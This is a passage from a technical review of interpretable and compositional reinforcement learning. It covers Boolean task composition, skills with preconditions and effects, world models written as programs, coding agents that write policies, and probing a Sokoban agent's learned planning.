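For the blue circle, the value under "not square" is $0.7 + (-0.3) - (-0.3) = 0.7$. The value under "blue" is also 0.7, so the minimum is 0.7. This is the highest number in the last column, so the agent goes to the blue circle.

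Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the combined values are the best possible under certain assumptions. All tasks must share the same states, actions and effects of actions, those effects must be deterministic, and rewards may differ between tasks only at the goals. For the full algebra, the reward at a goal must also take one of only two values. Under these conditions, an agent that learns the two tasks "blue" and "square" can combine them to solve 16 tasks. "Blue" and "square" together distinguish four kinds of object, and each kind can be a goal or not, which gives $2^4 = 16$ combinations.

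The value functions can be opaque. In one experiment, the agent saw a video game only as colour images, and neural networks estimated the values. After learning to collect blue objects and to collect squares, it could collect blue squares, anything blue or square, and anything blue or square but not both. Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe the method as a step towards interpretable reinforcement learning, because people can read the formula for a task. The formula shows what the agent is supposed to collect, but not whether the "blue" network responds to colour or to a shortcut that coincided with blue in training.

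*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows that much of this machinery is unnecessary. In the table, every number in the "blue" column also appears in the same row under "all" or "none", so the agent needs only those two value functions and a list of wanted goals. For "blue and not square", the list contains only the blue circle, so the agent takes that object's value from "all" and the other three from "none". The logic applies only to the list of goals, and the agent looks up the networks' values without combining them. In the video game, this version reached about the same final score with less training in total.

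### When actions have uncertain results

Suppose the room also has a chute that takes one step to enter and drops the agent at the blue square or the blue circle with equal probability. If the task is to reach any blue object, the chute is worth $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, more than the 0.8 for walking to the blue square. But the agent stores a separate value for each goal, and for either goal the chute has a 50% chance of dropping it at the wrong object. The penalty for ending at the wrong object is −10, so the chute's value is $-0.1 + 0.5 - 5 = -4.6$ for each blue object, and the agent never uses it even though it is the best choice.

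Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that, in the worst case, every non-empty set of wanted goals has its own best action. This happens in some environments where actions have uncertain results. With 16 goals, there are 65,535 such sets, and no small collection of learned parts covers them all. Making the value functions readable wouldn't help, because none of them contains the value of the chute to an agent that wants either blue object.

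In practice, the loss may be small. Nangue Tasse and colleagues reported policies that were identical or very close to the best ones even when the outcomes of actions were uncertain. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested the method in a grid of 16 rooms where the agent sometimes slipped in a random direction. Both versions did almost as well as possible when slips were rare, but the gap grew as slips became common. The gap was larger for the original version, perhaps because small errors add up when it combines several value functions. "Not" is the most prone to these errors because it adds and subtracts three estimates, while "and" and "or" only pick one of two. The two versions did about equally well in the video game, where the formulas are simpler.

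### Value functions without names

A part with a meaningful interface usually has a name that people understand, such as "blue". In *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2025) removed the names to see whether a language model could still combine the parts. They trained nine neural value functions for a small grid world, six for colours and three for object types, and labelled them Symbol_0 to Symbol_8. GPT-4 then had to turn instructions such as "pick up a red object that is not a ball" into formulas using these symbols.

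For each instruction, the language model proposed ten formulas, and the system ran each for 100 episodes. If a formula succeeded at least 92% of the time, the system saved it as an example for later instructions. Across 162 instructions, the success rate reached 92%, as high as when the system was given the correct formulas. A neural network trained directly on the instructions reached only about 80%, even though Cohen and colleagues included the 19 million steps used to train the value functions in their own method's total. Their agent did about as well on instructions it had not practised as on those it had. With the weaker language model GPT-3.5, it did no better than the directly trained network.

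So parts can combine well even if nobody can interpret their inner workings and the system that combines them isn't given their names, as long as each part has a fixed meaning that the system can discover by testing. Names save most of this testing. There are 288 formulas that join two of the nine symbols with "and" or "or", with or without "not" before each symbol. Anyone who knows that Symbol_0 means "red" and Symbol_7 means "ball" can write the right one on the first attempt. Hundreds of failed attempts do little harm in a simulated grid, but they would do a lot of damage if a robot made them in a real kitchen.

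### Skills with preconditions and effects

"And", "or" and "not" specify which goal the agent should reach. Longer tasks need several skills in a row. For these tasks, engineers often describe each skill by its *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before it starts, and its *effects*, the facts it makes true. Suppose "open barrier" has the effect "barrier open", and "push block" has the precondition "barrier open" and the effect "block in place". To get the block in place, a planning program first selects "push block", then selects "open barrier" to meet its precondition. It then runs the two skills in the opposite order. The program uses only the descriptions, so it makes the same plan whether the skills are decision trees or neural networks.

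The robot also needs to determine whether a fact such as "barrier open" is true. *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (Quartey, Castro and colleagues, 2026) builds this check into each skill. The skills, called PACTS, are neural networks that learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. Each one generates the next stretch of movements and, for each moment in it, a confidence between 0 and 1 that each fact will hold. A fact counts as true if its confidence is above 0.5. The robot runs a skill until its predicted effects hold, then plans again from the updated facts.

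Quartey and colleagues first checked whether the extra output makes the movements worse. They trained single networks on whole tasks, using four combinations of network type and training method, and ran each one seven times. In a two-dimensional game where a robot opens a barrier and pushes two blocks into place, PACTS had the highest average reward in all four combinations. In the best one, it scored 1.00, against 0.83 for a network that generates only movements. In two simulated kitchen tasks, the movement-only network did better in three of the four combinations, in one case scoring 0.99 against 0.91. The extra output therefore seems to reduce performance only slightly, and only in some cases.

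Evidence that PACTS skills combine well is thinner. In one run of the barrier game, the researchers asked the robot to put only one of the two blocks in place, a goal that the demonstrations had not covered separately. They closed the barrier while the robot was pushing the block, and the system detected this, reopened the barrier and finished the task. On a real robot, they combined skills for packing single cubes to pack chosen subsets, such as the red and yellow cubes. They give no success rates for either test. The researchers also wrote the list of facts, preconditions and effects by hand, and they note that plans become fragile if this list doesn't fit the task.

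### Why good skills fail together

Suppose a task has ten steps and the skill for each step succeeds 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$.

The whole task can succeed much less often than that, because researchers usually measure a skill's success rate from the kind of starting position it had in training, and another skill may leave the robot somewhere else. Suppose each of the ten skills succeeds 95% of the time from a good starting position and 70% from a poor one, and half of all handovers leave the robot in a poor one. The first skill still succeeds 95% of the time, but the other nine each succeed 82.5% of the time on average, so the whole task succeeds only about 17% of the time, even though each skill works well when tested alone.

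Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Priors-Guided Policy Learning*, describe this problem in terms of two sets of starting states, those from which a skill works and those from which its description implies that it will work. Suppose a skill for closing a drawer works when the gripper is within 10 cm of the handle. If the description gives 15 cm, a planner will sometimes start the skill where it fails. If it gives 2 cm, the planner won't use the skill in many states where it would work. A good description therefore covers nearly all of the states where the skill works and no others.

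Another way to keep the handoffs between skills reliable is to set a required success rate for each skill. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) starts with a requirement for the whole task, such as at least a 95% chance of reaching the goal, and splits it into requirements for the separate skills. The paper proves that if every skill meets its own requirement, the combination meets the overall one. If training can't get a skill to its required rate, the method recalculates the requirements and trains again. For example, two skills in a row that each succeed 95% of the time give an overall rate of just over 90%. If the second skill can't get above 92%, the first has to reach about 97.8% to keep the overall rate at 90%. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) presents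 the same approach in a later version.

The guarantee doesn't depend on anyone reading the policies, but someone has to show that each skill meets its requirement from every state where the previous skill might stop. For a sequence of ten skills to succeed 95% of the time, each has to succeed about 99.5% of the time. Establishing that rate for one skill with 95% confidence takes roughly 600 trials without a failure.

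### Hiding the descriptions

Jiang and colleagues come closest to testing what readable descriptions contribute. Their system, APPL, also learns from demonstrations. A language model divides the demonstrations into skills and proposes several assumptions about what each skill should depend on. For example, it might propose that grasping depends only on the gripper's position relative to the object, so that the skill works wherever the object is. The system trains a separate neural policy for each assumption. It then writes a description of each policy, including the assumption, the states expected before and after the policy runs, the range of situations in training and the results of some test runs. A second language model reads these descriptions and chooses which policy to run next.

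The assumptions make the individual skills more robust. With only two demonstrations for each of six simulated tasks, policies trained this way succeeded in 89.6% of unfamiliar layouts, compared with 29.0% for the same kind of network without an assumption. In five demonstrations of an assembly task, the positions of a nut and its destination were correlated, so the policy relied on the destination's position when it should have used only the nut's. Test runs, rather than a reading of the policy, revealed that it failed when the two positions no longer matched. The language model used these results to reduce the policy's access to information about the destination until the nut was off the table, and success in unfamiliar layouts rose from 41% to 94%.

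Jiang and colleagues tested composition on five longer simulated tasks, such as swapping blocks between a drawer and a pad, with twelve demonstrations each. They tried 40 layouts with objects in unfamiliar positions, 40 cases in which the task started or ended partway through, and 16 new combinations of skills.

| System | Objects moved | Different start or end | New combinations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
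| APPL | 50.0% | 92.5% | 8 of 16 |
| APPL, only test results and end conditions visible | 45.0% | 72.5% | 3 of 16 |
| APPL, descriptions hidden | 20.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 16 |
| APPL, fixed order of skills | 22.5% | 52.5% | 1 of 16 |
| One general policy, called by skill name | 32.5% | 70.0% | 6 of 16 |
| One policy for the whole task | 10.0% | – | – |

The first four systems use the same trained policies. The language model performed much worse in all three tests when it could see each skill's name but not its description. For example, a description helped with one new combination, in which the task was to return a full container without pouring anything out. The notes for the "return container" policy described an empty container, but the description also included the fact that the policy ignores the contents. The language model inferred that the policy could return a full container too, and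 the policy did.

These results call for caution because the library has four policies for each skill, so without descriptions the language model has to choose blindly among four policies with the same name. A library with one policy per skill might lose much less without them. The general policy, which the same language model called by name alone, completed six new combinations, only two fewer than APPL. The test also covered only 16 combinations. APPL, with the full descriptions, and the version with only the test results and end conditions had different outcomes on seven of them, and APPL succeeded on six of those seven. If the extra text made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur one time in eight.

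Descriptions can also mislead. In a peg-insertion task, a test report steered the language model away from a policy that would have worked and toward another. APPL succeeded in one of eight layouts with moved objects, while a version without test reports succeeded in all eight. The test runs had all started from states in the demonstrations, so they were a poor guide to how the policies would perform from unfamiliar states.

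### Agents that name their current objective

An older study varied how easily a network's internal state could be read. In *Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Van der Meer, Pirotta and Bruni (2020) trained agents in a grid world to follow instructions such as "go to the green ball before go to the green box". They trained the network together with a simple classifier that read its internal state, so that the classifier could name the object the agent should be heading for at every step. The comparison agent had the same network but was trained without the classifier.

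The researchers then gave both agents instructions involving an object with a new colour, a new type or both. The table shows success rates without and with the classifier:

| Kind of instruction | New colour | New type | Both new |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two objects, "before" | 76% → 77% | 22% → 35% | 31% → 41% |
| Two objects, "before" or "after" | 67% → 68% | 12% → 25% | 14% → 40% |
| Two objects, some visited two or three times | 45% → 59% | 17% → 10% | 28% → 11% |
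| Three objects | 48% → 54% | 7% → 24% | 13% → 33% |

The agents with a classifier did better in 10 of the 12 comparisons, although results varied a lot between training runs. The classifier's training labels also gave the network a hint about which part of the instruction it was on. The comparison agent never received this hint, so the gains may come from the hint rather than from the more readable internal state.

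Another result suggests the same. Van der Meer and colleagues repeated the experiment on the two simplest kinds of instruction with at most three labels per episode. The internal state was harder to read than with a label at every step, yet the success rate rose further in five of six comparisons. The study also concerns a single network that follows a compound instruction, so it can't show whether separately trained skills would combine better if people could read them.

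### What a readable interior could add

None of these experiments compares readable and opaque skills that have the same interface. A planner that uses only preconditions and effects ignores how a skill works inside, so the comparison would only make sense with human readers. Researchers could distil neural skills into decision trees, keep the trees that perform as well as the originals, and ask engineers to combine them to perform new tasks. Half the engineers would get only descriptions of the skills, and the other half would also get the trees.

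The trees would probably be most useful for checking whether the descriptions are true. In the container task, the language model relied on a note that the policy ignores the contents. If the policy were a tree over named inputs, an engineer could check the note by searching the tree for tests on the contents. With a neural network, the engineer would have to trust the note or try the policy with a full container. Reading the tree would help less in the peg task, where the question was which policy works better in unfamiliar layouts, because the answer depends on physics as much as on the policy.

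Any loss of performance also compounds when skills are combined. Decision trees often do worse than neural networks at controlling simulated robots. If making each skill readable lowered its success rate from 95% to 90%, a ten-step task would succeed about 35% of the time instead of 60%.

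## What can be built on a world model written as a program?

A planner can use a skill's description to find out what the skill needs and what it achieves. A world model written as a program provides more, because it computes what each action will do, and a person can read, run and edit it. Language models can now write such programs. Planners can search in them, neural policies can train in them, and coding agents can turn them into policies. But machines have done nearly all of the reading and repairing so far, which limits what we can learn about people from these systems.

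### Write, replay, revise, plan

WorldCoder, which Tang, Key and Ellis introduced in 2024, is the usual starting point for this work. It and its successors share a basic loop:

1. A language model gets some recorded experience and writes code that predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and an action.
2. Ordinary software runs the code on the recorded steps and compares each prediction with what happened.
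3. The language model gets the mismatches and revises the code.
4. A planner tries out sequences of actions in the code, and the agent carries out the best one. This adds new experience to the record.

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) stresses that the language model only writes the code, and the code is the world model. The same state and action therefore always give the same prediction, and anyone can replay it.

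Suppose the delivery robot's bridge holds on dry days and always gives way in the rain. The first draft of the program has the robot reach the far bank every time. The record contains 20 crossings, ten of them in the rain, so the replay finds ten mismatches. The language model notices what they have in common and adds a condition:

```
def cross_bridge(weather):
    if weather == "rain":
        return "in the river"
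    return "far bank"
```

The planner now takes the bridge on dry days, for a return of 9, and the road on wet days, for a return of 5. Unlike a model with a single entry for the bridge, a program can gain a condition for the weather, as long as the record includes it.

But a program that lists the ten dates on which the robot fell in would fit the record just as well, and it could not predict future falls. The loop therefore needs a way to distinguish a rule from a memorised list.

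### When is a patch an improvement?

In *PatchWorld*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026) judge each revision on recordings that the language model didn't use to write the program. Their seven environments, which include household chores, an online shop and the word game Wordle, are text-only. Much of the state is hidden, such as the contents of a closed drawer, so the program keeps a record of what is probably true. It predicts how an action will change that record, turns the prediction into text, and corrects the record when the real text arrives.

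The language model writes a first version from up to 60 examples, chosen so that each kind of action appears with both successes and failures. Software then replays the program on separate validation recordings. For each repair, the language model gets the current program, a summary of its faults and 16 mismatches, with the most severe first. The software scores each proposed version by adding up its errors:

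$$\text{score} = \sum_{e} \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\sigma(e)\right)$$

Here $\sigma(e)$ is a fixed rank for how serious that type of error is. A new version replaces the old one only if its score is lower, or if the scores are equal and it makes fewer errors.

Suppose badly worded predictions have rank 0 and wrong changes to the state have rank 4. A program with ten badly worded predictions scores 10. A patch corrects three of them but introduces two wrong changes to the state, so the patched program scores $7 + 2 \times 2 = 11$. The method rejects the patch even though the number of errors fell from ten to nine. It would also reject the list of dates, because the validation recordings come from other days.

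To test the programs, Bai and colleagues had a language model propose actions, the program predict the result of each, and the language model choose one. Agents with PatchWorld's programs completed 76.4% of tasks on average, compared with 64.4% for agents with WorldCoder's. Agents that used a language model for the predictions completed 75.7%, but those predictions took about 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task, while the program's took none.

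An agent with no world model reached 74.4%, so the programs barely improved success. That small lead depends on the Maze environment, where every score is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests very few test mazes. Without Maze, the averages are 72.4% with PatchWorld's programs and 72.9% with no world model, so the saving in tokens is much clearer than any gain in success.

More accurate predictions didn't always help either. When Bai and colleagues added a table of exact phrases from the training recordings, the predicted text matched the real text better (a score of 0.69 instead of 0.57), but the success rate fell from 76.4% to 72.9%. This is a problem for any rule that accepts patches because they reduce prediction errors, since predicting the text more accurately doesn't necessarily make it clearer which action is best.

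For each repair, the language model returns a complete new program rather than a patch, so a person who wanted to check the repair would first have to find out what had changed.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

In PatchWorld, the recordings are fixed before the language model starts. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the language model gather its own evidence. They tested their system on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games on coloured grids. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal.

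The language model writes a program that predicts what the screen will show next. One tool replays the program on everything that has happened and reports the mismatches. Another uses the program to search for a sequence of actions that reaches a chosen target. The agent then carries out the plan one action at a time, and the software stops it at the first wrong prediction. These live predictions serve the same purpose as PatchWorld's validation recordings, because the program makes each one before the result is known.

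Replaying the whole history matters because a repair for one level can break another. In a game about mirrors, a version of the agent without the replay tool changed how its program identified the active piece. The change improved predictions on the current level but reduced agreement with the full history from 97.7% to 65.2%. The complete system's final program for this game reproduced 99.6% of its history, so the agent evidently doesn't have to fix every mismatch before it acts, whereas PatchWorld's acceptance rule is binding.

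Across 25 public games, Schema scored 99.2% with the language model Claude Fable 5, compared with 58.7% for the same model in Claude Code, an ordinary coding tool. The score depends on how many levels an agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. With a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, Zeng and colleagues removed one component at a time and ran each version on the ten games that took people the most actions:

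| Version | Score |
|---|---:|
| Complete system | 72.9% |
| No replay of past experience | 62.3% |
| No planning tools | 59.2% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check of predictions while acting | 52.4% |

The program did better than prose by 14 points, but this doesn't show that the benefit comes from readability, since prose is readable too. Software can't run prose, so the prose version presumably lost the automatic replay and search, which even a program with meaningless variable names would have allowed.

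Zeng and colleagues also give a good example of combining parts. In MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms, a player on ice keeps sliding until something stops it. The agent worked out this rule after about 2,600 actions. Roughly 25,000 actions later, it reached an icy room it had never seen. It added the room's layout to its program and, without any retraining, used the rule and a standard search algorithm to find a route of 38 actions to a gem. Every prediction along the way was correct.

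### Multiplying many small programs

WorldCoder looks for one program that describes the whole world. This gets harder as the world gets more complicated, and there is no simple way to give less weight to a part of the program that is probably wrong. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) splits the world model into hundreds of short programs, called experts. Each predicts one property of one type of object, such as the player's horizontal velocity.

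The system turns each expert's prediction into probabilities by putting most of the probability on the predicted value and spreading a little over the others. It then multiplies the experts together:

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid \text{history}) \;\propto\; \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1} \mid \text{history})^{\theta_i}$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, $p_i$ is the probability from expert $i$, and the weight $\theta_i$ sets how much that expert counts. The symbol $\propto$ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

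Suppose a player can move at −2 (left), 0 or 2 (right). One expert predicts −2 whenever the player presses "left", and has a weight of 1. Another predicts 0 whenever the player touches a wall, and has a weight of 2. The player presses "left" while touching a wall:

| Velocity | "Left" expert | "Wall" expert | Product | Prediction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 | 11% |
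| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001 | 1% |

The combined model predicts that the player will stay put. Without the wall expert, it would give −2 a probability of 80%, which would move the player through the wall. Deleting the expert changes nothing away from walls, because an expert whose condition isn't met gives every value the same probability. It multiplies every row by the same number, which cancels out when the results are scaled.

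This makes the effect of adding or removing an expert unusually easy to predict, but only if the expert's weight is right. If both experts had a weight of 1, the model would give −2 and 0 a 47% chance each. An engineer who adds a rule by hand therefore has to choose its weight or fit it to data. Piriyakulkij and colleagues refit all the weights together when new observations arrive, so adding one expert can change the weights of the others.

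The fitting also separates good explanations from bad ones. Suppose a player starts to climb while touching both a ladder and an unidentified object. The language model proposes several possible causes, and the system writes an expert for each. If the player later touches the object without climbing, the expert that treats the object as the cause predicts badly and its weight falls. The system deletes experts with weights below 0.01.

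### Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested these models on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key. The system started from a demonstration of under 1,000 frames for each game. They also made a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents, and a version of Montezuma's Revenge with the ladders and skulls rearranged, but gave the system no new demonstrations for either. WorldCoder used the same planner, so the two systems differ only in their world models.

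| Agent | Pong | Pong, altered | Montezuma | Montezuma, altered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random play | −20.67 | −20.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned more from little experience than the other methods, and only it reached the key in Montezuma's Revenge. But it still lost at Pong by about 21 points to 9 (a score of −12.33), and PPO overtook it after more than a million steps. The Montezuma's Revenge result is also less reliable than it looks, because the agent reached the key in only five of nine planning attempts, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues count repeated attempts with the same starting model as part of training.

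The altered games are better evidence for composition, because the experts for balls and paddles, or for ladders and skulls, still worked when the objects appeared in new numbers and places. However, Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that a neural network can also be split into parts, and a program doesn't have to be. Their experiments don't include a neural model divided in the same way, so they can't show how much of the benefit comes from the code.

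Combining separate predictions can also produce impossible scenes, such as a player whose feet are inside a conveyor belt. The system therefore learns some hard constraints, for example that the player's feet must line up with the top of the belt. Without these constraints, the agent reached the key in two of nine attempts instead of five, although the share of correctly predicted screens hardly changed (30% versus 31%). As in PatchWorld, prediction accuracy was a poor guide to how useful the model was.

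The programs can also be used to train neural policies. A policy that first trained inside the world model needed about 200,000 steps in the real game to do better than random play, while one trained from scratch needed a million. The policy trained this way is still an ordinary neural network, so a readable world model doesn't make every agent built on it readable.

All of this depends on a list of the objects on the screen. The researchers extracted the list from the game's memory with a tool they had to correct by hand for both games, which is why they didn't test more games.

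### From source code straight to a policy

The systems described so far have to learn their world models. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) instead gave a coding agent the environment's source code, which contains its exact rules and rewards. The agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, read the code and wrote a program to act as the policy, which it could then test and revise. The finished policies ran without a language model and received the same observations as the reinforcement learning agents they competed with.

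On 16 tasks in which the coding agent could try out its policies, the results beat the model-free agents on all but one, a StarCraft battle of eight units against nine. They also needed far less experience. The table shows the average number of steps before each method reached a set target:

| Task | Coding agent | Model-free agent | DreamerV3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DoorKey (fetch a key, open a door) | 1,789 | not reached | 400,000 |
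| FourRooms (find a goal) | 3,651 | not reached | 3,100,000 |
| LunarLander, no wind | 20,316 | 2,133,333 | 1,100,000 |
| BipedalWalker (two-legged robot) | 529,773 | 633,333 | 2,166,667 |

The coding agent's step count for DoorKey includes a final check of 100 episodes. That leaves fewer than 18 steps per episode, so the agent can have done little trial and error, and its program must have been nearly right when first run. On BipedalWalker, where walking depends on finely tuned movements, the coding agent needed almost as many steps as the model-free one, and DreamerV3 learned a better policy.

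Precise control was also the coding agent's main weakness when it had to work from fixed recordings and couldn't try anything out. On nine tasks with simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, it averaged 59.9, compared with 80.6 for the best reinforcement learning method. Distilled decision trees struggled with some of the same robots. The coding agent seems to have a similar problem to a person who knows the laws of motion but can't write down how to walk.

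Some of its policies are easy to follow. In one StarCraft battle, a unit called a Stalker retreats if the nearest enemy Zealot is within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 if the Stalker has just attacked. But for one running robot, the coding agent wrote a program that calculates each movement by comparing the current state with states drawn from 10,000 recorded steps, using a statistical method called kernel ridge regression. A programmer could understand this code, but nobody could work out the robot's next movement by hand.

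### Did reading the source code help?

Zhang and colleagues repeated the 16 tasks without giving the coding agent the source code. The agent had only the task descriptions, the public documentation and the results of its own tests. The policies it wrote also beat the model-free agents on 15 of the 16 tasks. The policies written with the source code scored higher than those written without it on eight tasks, lower on three and the same on five.

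The comparison with reinforcement learning is therefore mostly evidence about the coding agent, not about readable world models. Access to the source code did help somewhat. On BipedalWalker, it raised the average score from 236 to 296 and made the results much more consistent. In FourRooms, the agent always succeeded with or without the source code, but having it reduced the number of actions per episode from 34.4 to 28.4. The code specifies that each inner wall has exactly one opening, so the agent could rule out unseen parts of a wall.

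The clearest benefit came in a simulated kitchen, where the coding agent again had only recordings. On a set of recordings with few complete successes, the policies completed all four chores in 92.3% of episodes with the source code and 3.0% without it. The rewards in the recordings showed only that the robot had finished something, while the source code showed which object had reached the right position.

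Even the agents that weren't given the source code may have known the rules, because GPT-6 Astra, like the language model that revised rules for Atari games, could have seen these public benchmarks in training. If so, the comparison would understate how much access to the source helps. The comparison with reinforcement learning would also be unfair, because reinforcement learning agents started from nothing. Changing a few rules in each environment would help settle this, since an agent relying on memory would then write policies for the original game. Zeng and colleagues' results are less open to this objection because ARC-AGI-3 is designed around unfamiliar rules, although its public games have been available since March 2026.

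The step counts don't include the computation needed to run the coding agent, which Zhang and colleagues say should also be considered. A method that needs only 1,789 steps but a great deal of computation is more attractive for a robot that can break than for a video game that runs thousands of times faster than real time.

### Repairs by machines

Many repairs in these experiments succeeded. For instance, when the BipedalWalker robot fell over under the coding agent's first policy, the agent examined the failures and lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 in two rules. In the example that Zhang and colleagues show, the robot then stayed upright until time ran out.

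Reading without testing was less dependable. Zhang and colleagues changed some of the tasks and let the coding agent revise its old policy once, reading the new source code but not running anything. In a grid with moving obstacles and a random layout, success rose from 15% to 100%. But when units in the eight-against-nine battle could see further, the old policy won 98% of the time and the revised one only 71%. PatchWorld's acceptance rule is meant to catch harmful repairs like this by running the program.

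These results also don't show that a person could have made the repairs. Learning a policy in few steps doesn't necessarily make an agent easy to debug, and a language model can read thousands of lines in the time a person needs for a page. PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge has over 4,000 lines, although the task of reaching the key takes place in a single room. After 20,000 actions in MazeBench, Schema's program had about 2,000 lines, a third as many as the notes of the version that used prose. Both programs are easier to search than a neural network's weights, and a failed prediction gives the reader a place to start looking for the error. But none of these papers tested whether people could find a wrong rule, with or without a replay tool.

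Using the true source code also carries a risk that doesn't show up in these benchmarks, because the agent read the same code that ran the test. A policy written from a robot simulator's source code will inherit any errors in how the simulator models the real robot.

Some environments may be impossible to model as a program. Li and colleagues recommend code when the rules are fixed and can be written down, as in games, software tools and app menus. They consider it unsuitable when predictions depend on broad everyday knowledge. Even where code works, someone has to build a new program for each environment. A developer could write the fixed rules as code and leave the rest to a language model, but then only part of the world model would be readable. Li and colleagues describe this combination as underexplored.

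## Can an ordinary neural agent be debugged as well without being built to be read?

To build a readable policy or world model, researchers have to supply a list of objects, keep a decision tree small or find an environment whose rules fit into code. They can avoid these requirements by training whichever neural agent performs best and studying it afterwards.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to prefer studying an ordinary neural agent to building a readable one. It examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent has no separate world model and nobody programmed it to plan, yet agents of its type outperform ones that search a learned model, such as MuZero. It had learned its own search method, which works forwards from the boxes and backwards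 from the targets at the same time. A designer who insisted on a readable planner might have ruled that method out. Bush and colleagues conclude that designers may do better to let agents learn how to plan than to impose a standard method.

Researchers call the study of a network's inner workings *mechanistic interpretability*. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that safety measures based only on a model's behaviour can miss serious faults such as deception. They also say it isn't clear that current methods for looking inside a model can catch what those measures miss.

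### Heat maps

A heat map colours each part of the screen by how much it affects the network's output. To make one, software blurs a small patch, reruns the network and records how much its action scores change. Suppose a network gives "left" a score of 2.0 and "right" a score of 1.5. Blurring the ball changes these to 1.2 and 1.6, so the ball shows up brightly. Blurring a piece of wall doesn't change the scores, so the wall stays dark. Other versions cover a whole object or calculate the effect of a tiny change to each pixel.

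In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents based on heat maps in 11 papers. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but the papers backed only three of the 46 with further experiments. Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the state of the game rather than the pixels.

In Breakout, a good way to score is to knock a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball behind them. Heat maps light up at the tunnel, but a test found that this isn't evidence that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If it were, the bright spot should have followed the tunnel when researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew when they moved right, and moving the ball and paddle too didn't restore the pattern. The agent may still aim at tunnels, since the researchers measured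 the heat maps and not where the agent sent the ball.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the score display was often as bright on the maps as the player. Atrey and colleagues made the display show random, frozen, falling or repeatedly reset scores. All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because it died early, but the display stayed about as bright. So the maps showed an odd cue that the agent depended on, but they couldn't show which changes to it would do harm. A third idea, that enemies get brighter as they approach the player, was wrong because brightness had almost nothing to do with distance.

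Atrey and colleagues conclude that heat maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. In Amidar, exploring would have been enough to show an engineer where to look. The heat maps of Pong agents highlighted nothing odd, so they would not have helped in this way.

### Reading a plan from a network's activity

A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to read a named concept from the numbers inside a network. The Sokoban network keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of its three layers. Bush and colleagues asked whether these numbers encode what will happen on that square later. One concept was the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square: up, down, left, right or never. The other was the direction of the agent's own next step onto it. For each class $k$, the probe computes a score

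$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where $g$ is the list of 32 numbers and $w_k$ is a list of 32 weights that the probe learns from 3,000 games. It picks the class with the highest score. With five classes, the probe has only 160 weights, so it is unlikely to be working out the plan by itself. As a check, the researchers trained similar probes on the board instead of the network's activity, and these did far worse.

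A successful probe shows that the information is present, not that the agent uses it. Researchers therefore *intervene*, which means changing the activity and watching whether the behaviour changes to match. Bush and colleagues added the probe's own weights to the numbers for a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

This raises the square's score for class $k$, such as "push right", by $w_k \cdot w_k$, which is always positive. A higher score does not guarantee that the agent will then push right.

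To answer it, they designed levels that the agent could solve by a short route or a long one. Without interference, the agent takes the short one. They marked the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with the right direction, then counted how often the agent solved the level the long way. For comparison, they made the same edits with random weights of a similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
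|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent seems to act on the plan that the probes detect, and does so more reliably for its own movements than for the boxes. But random edits also worked about 30% of the time in most cases, so a single edit that changes behaviour is weak evidence that anyone has understood the network.

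### Why the agent blocks the corridor

Those edits made a good agent take a worse route. An engineer wants the reverse, which Bush and colleagues also tried. In one set of levels, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. If the agent pushes the first box onto the nearby target, it blocks the corridor and can't finish. The agent solved none of the 200 levels.

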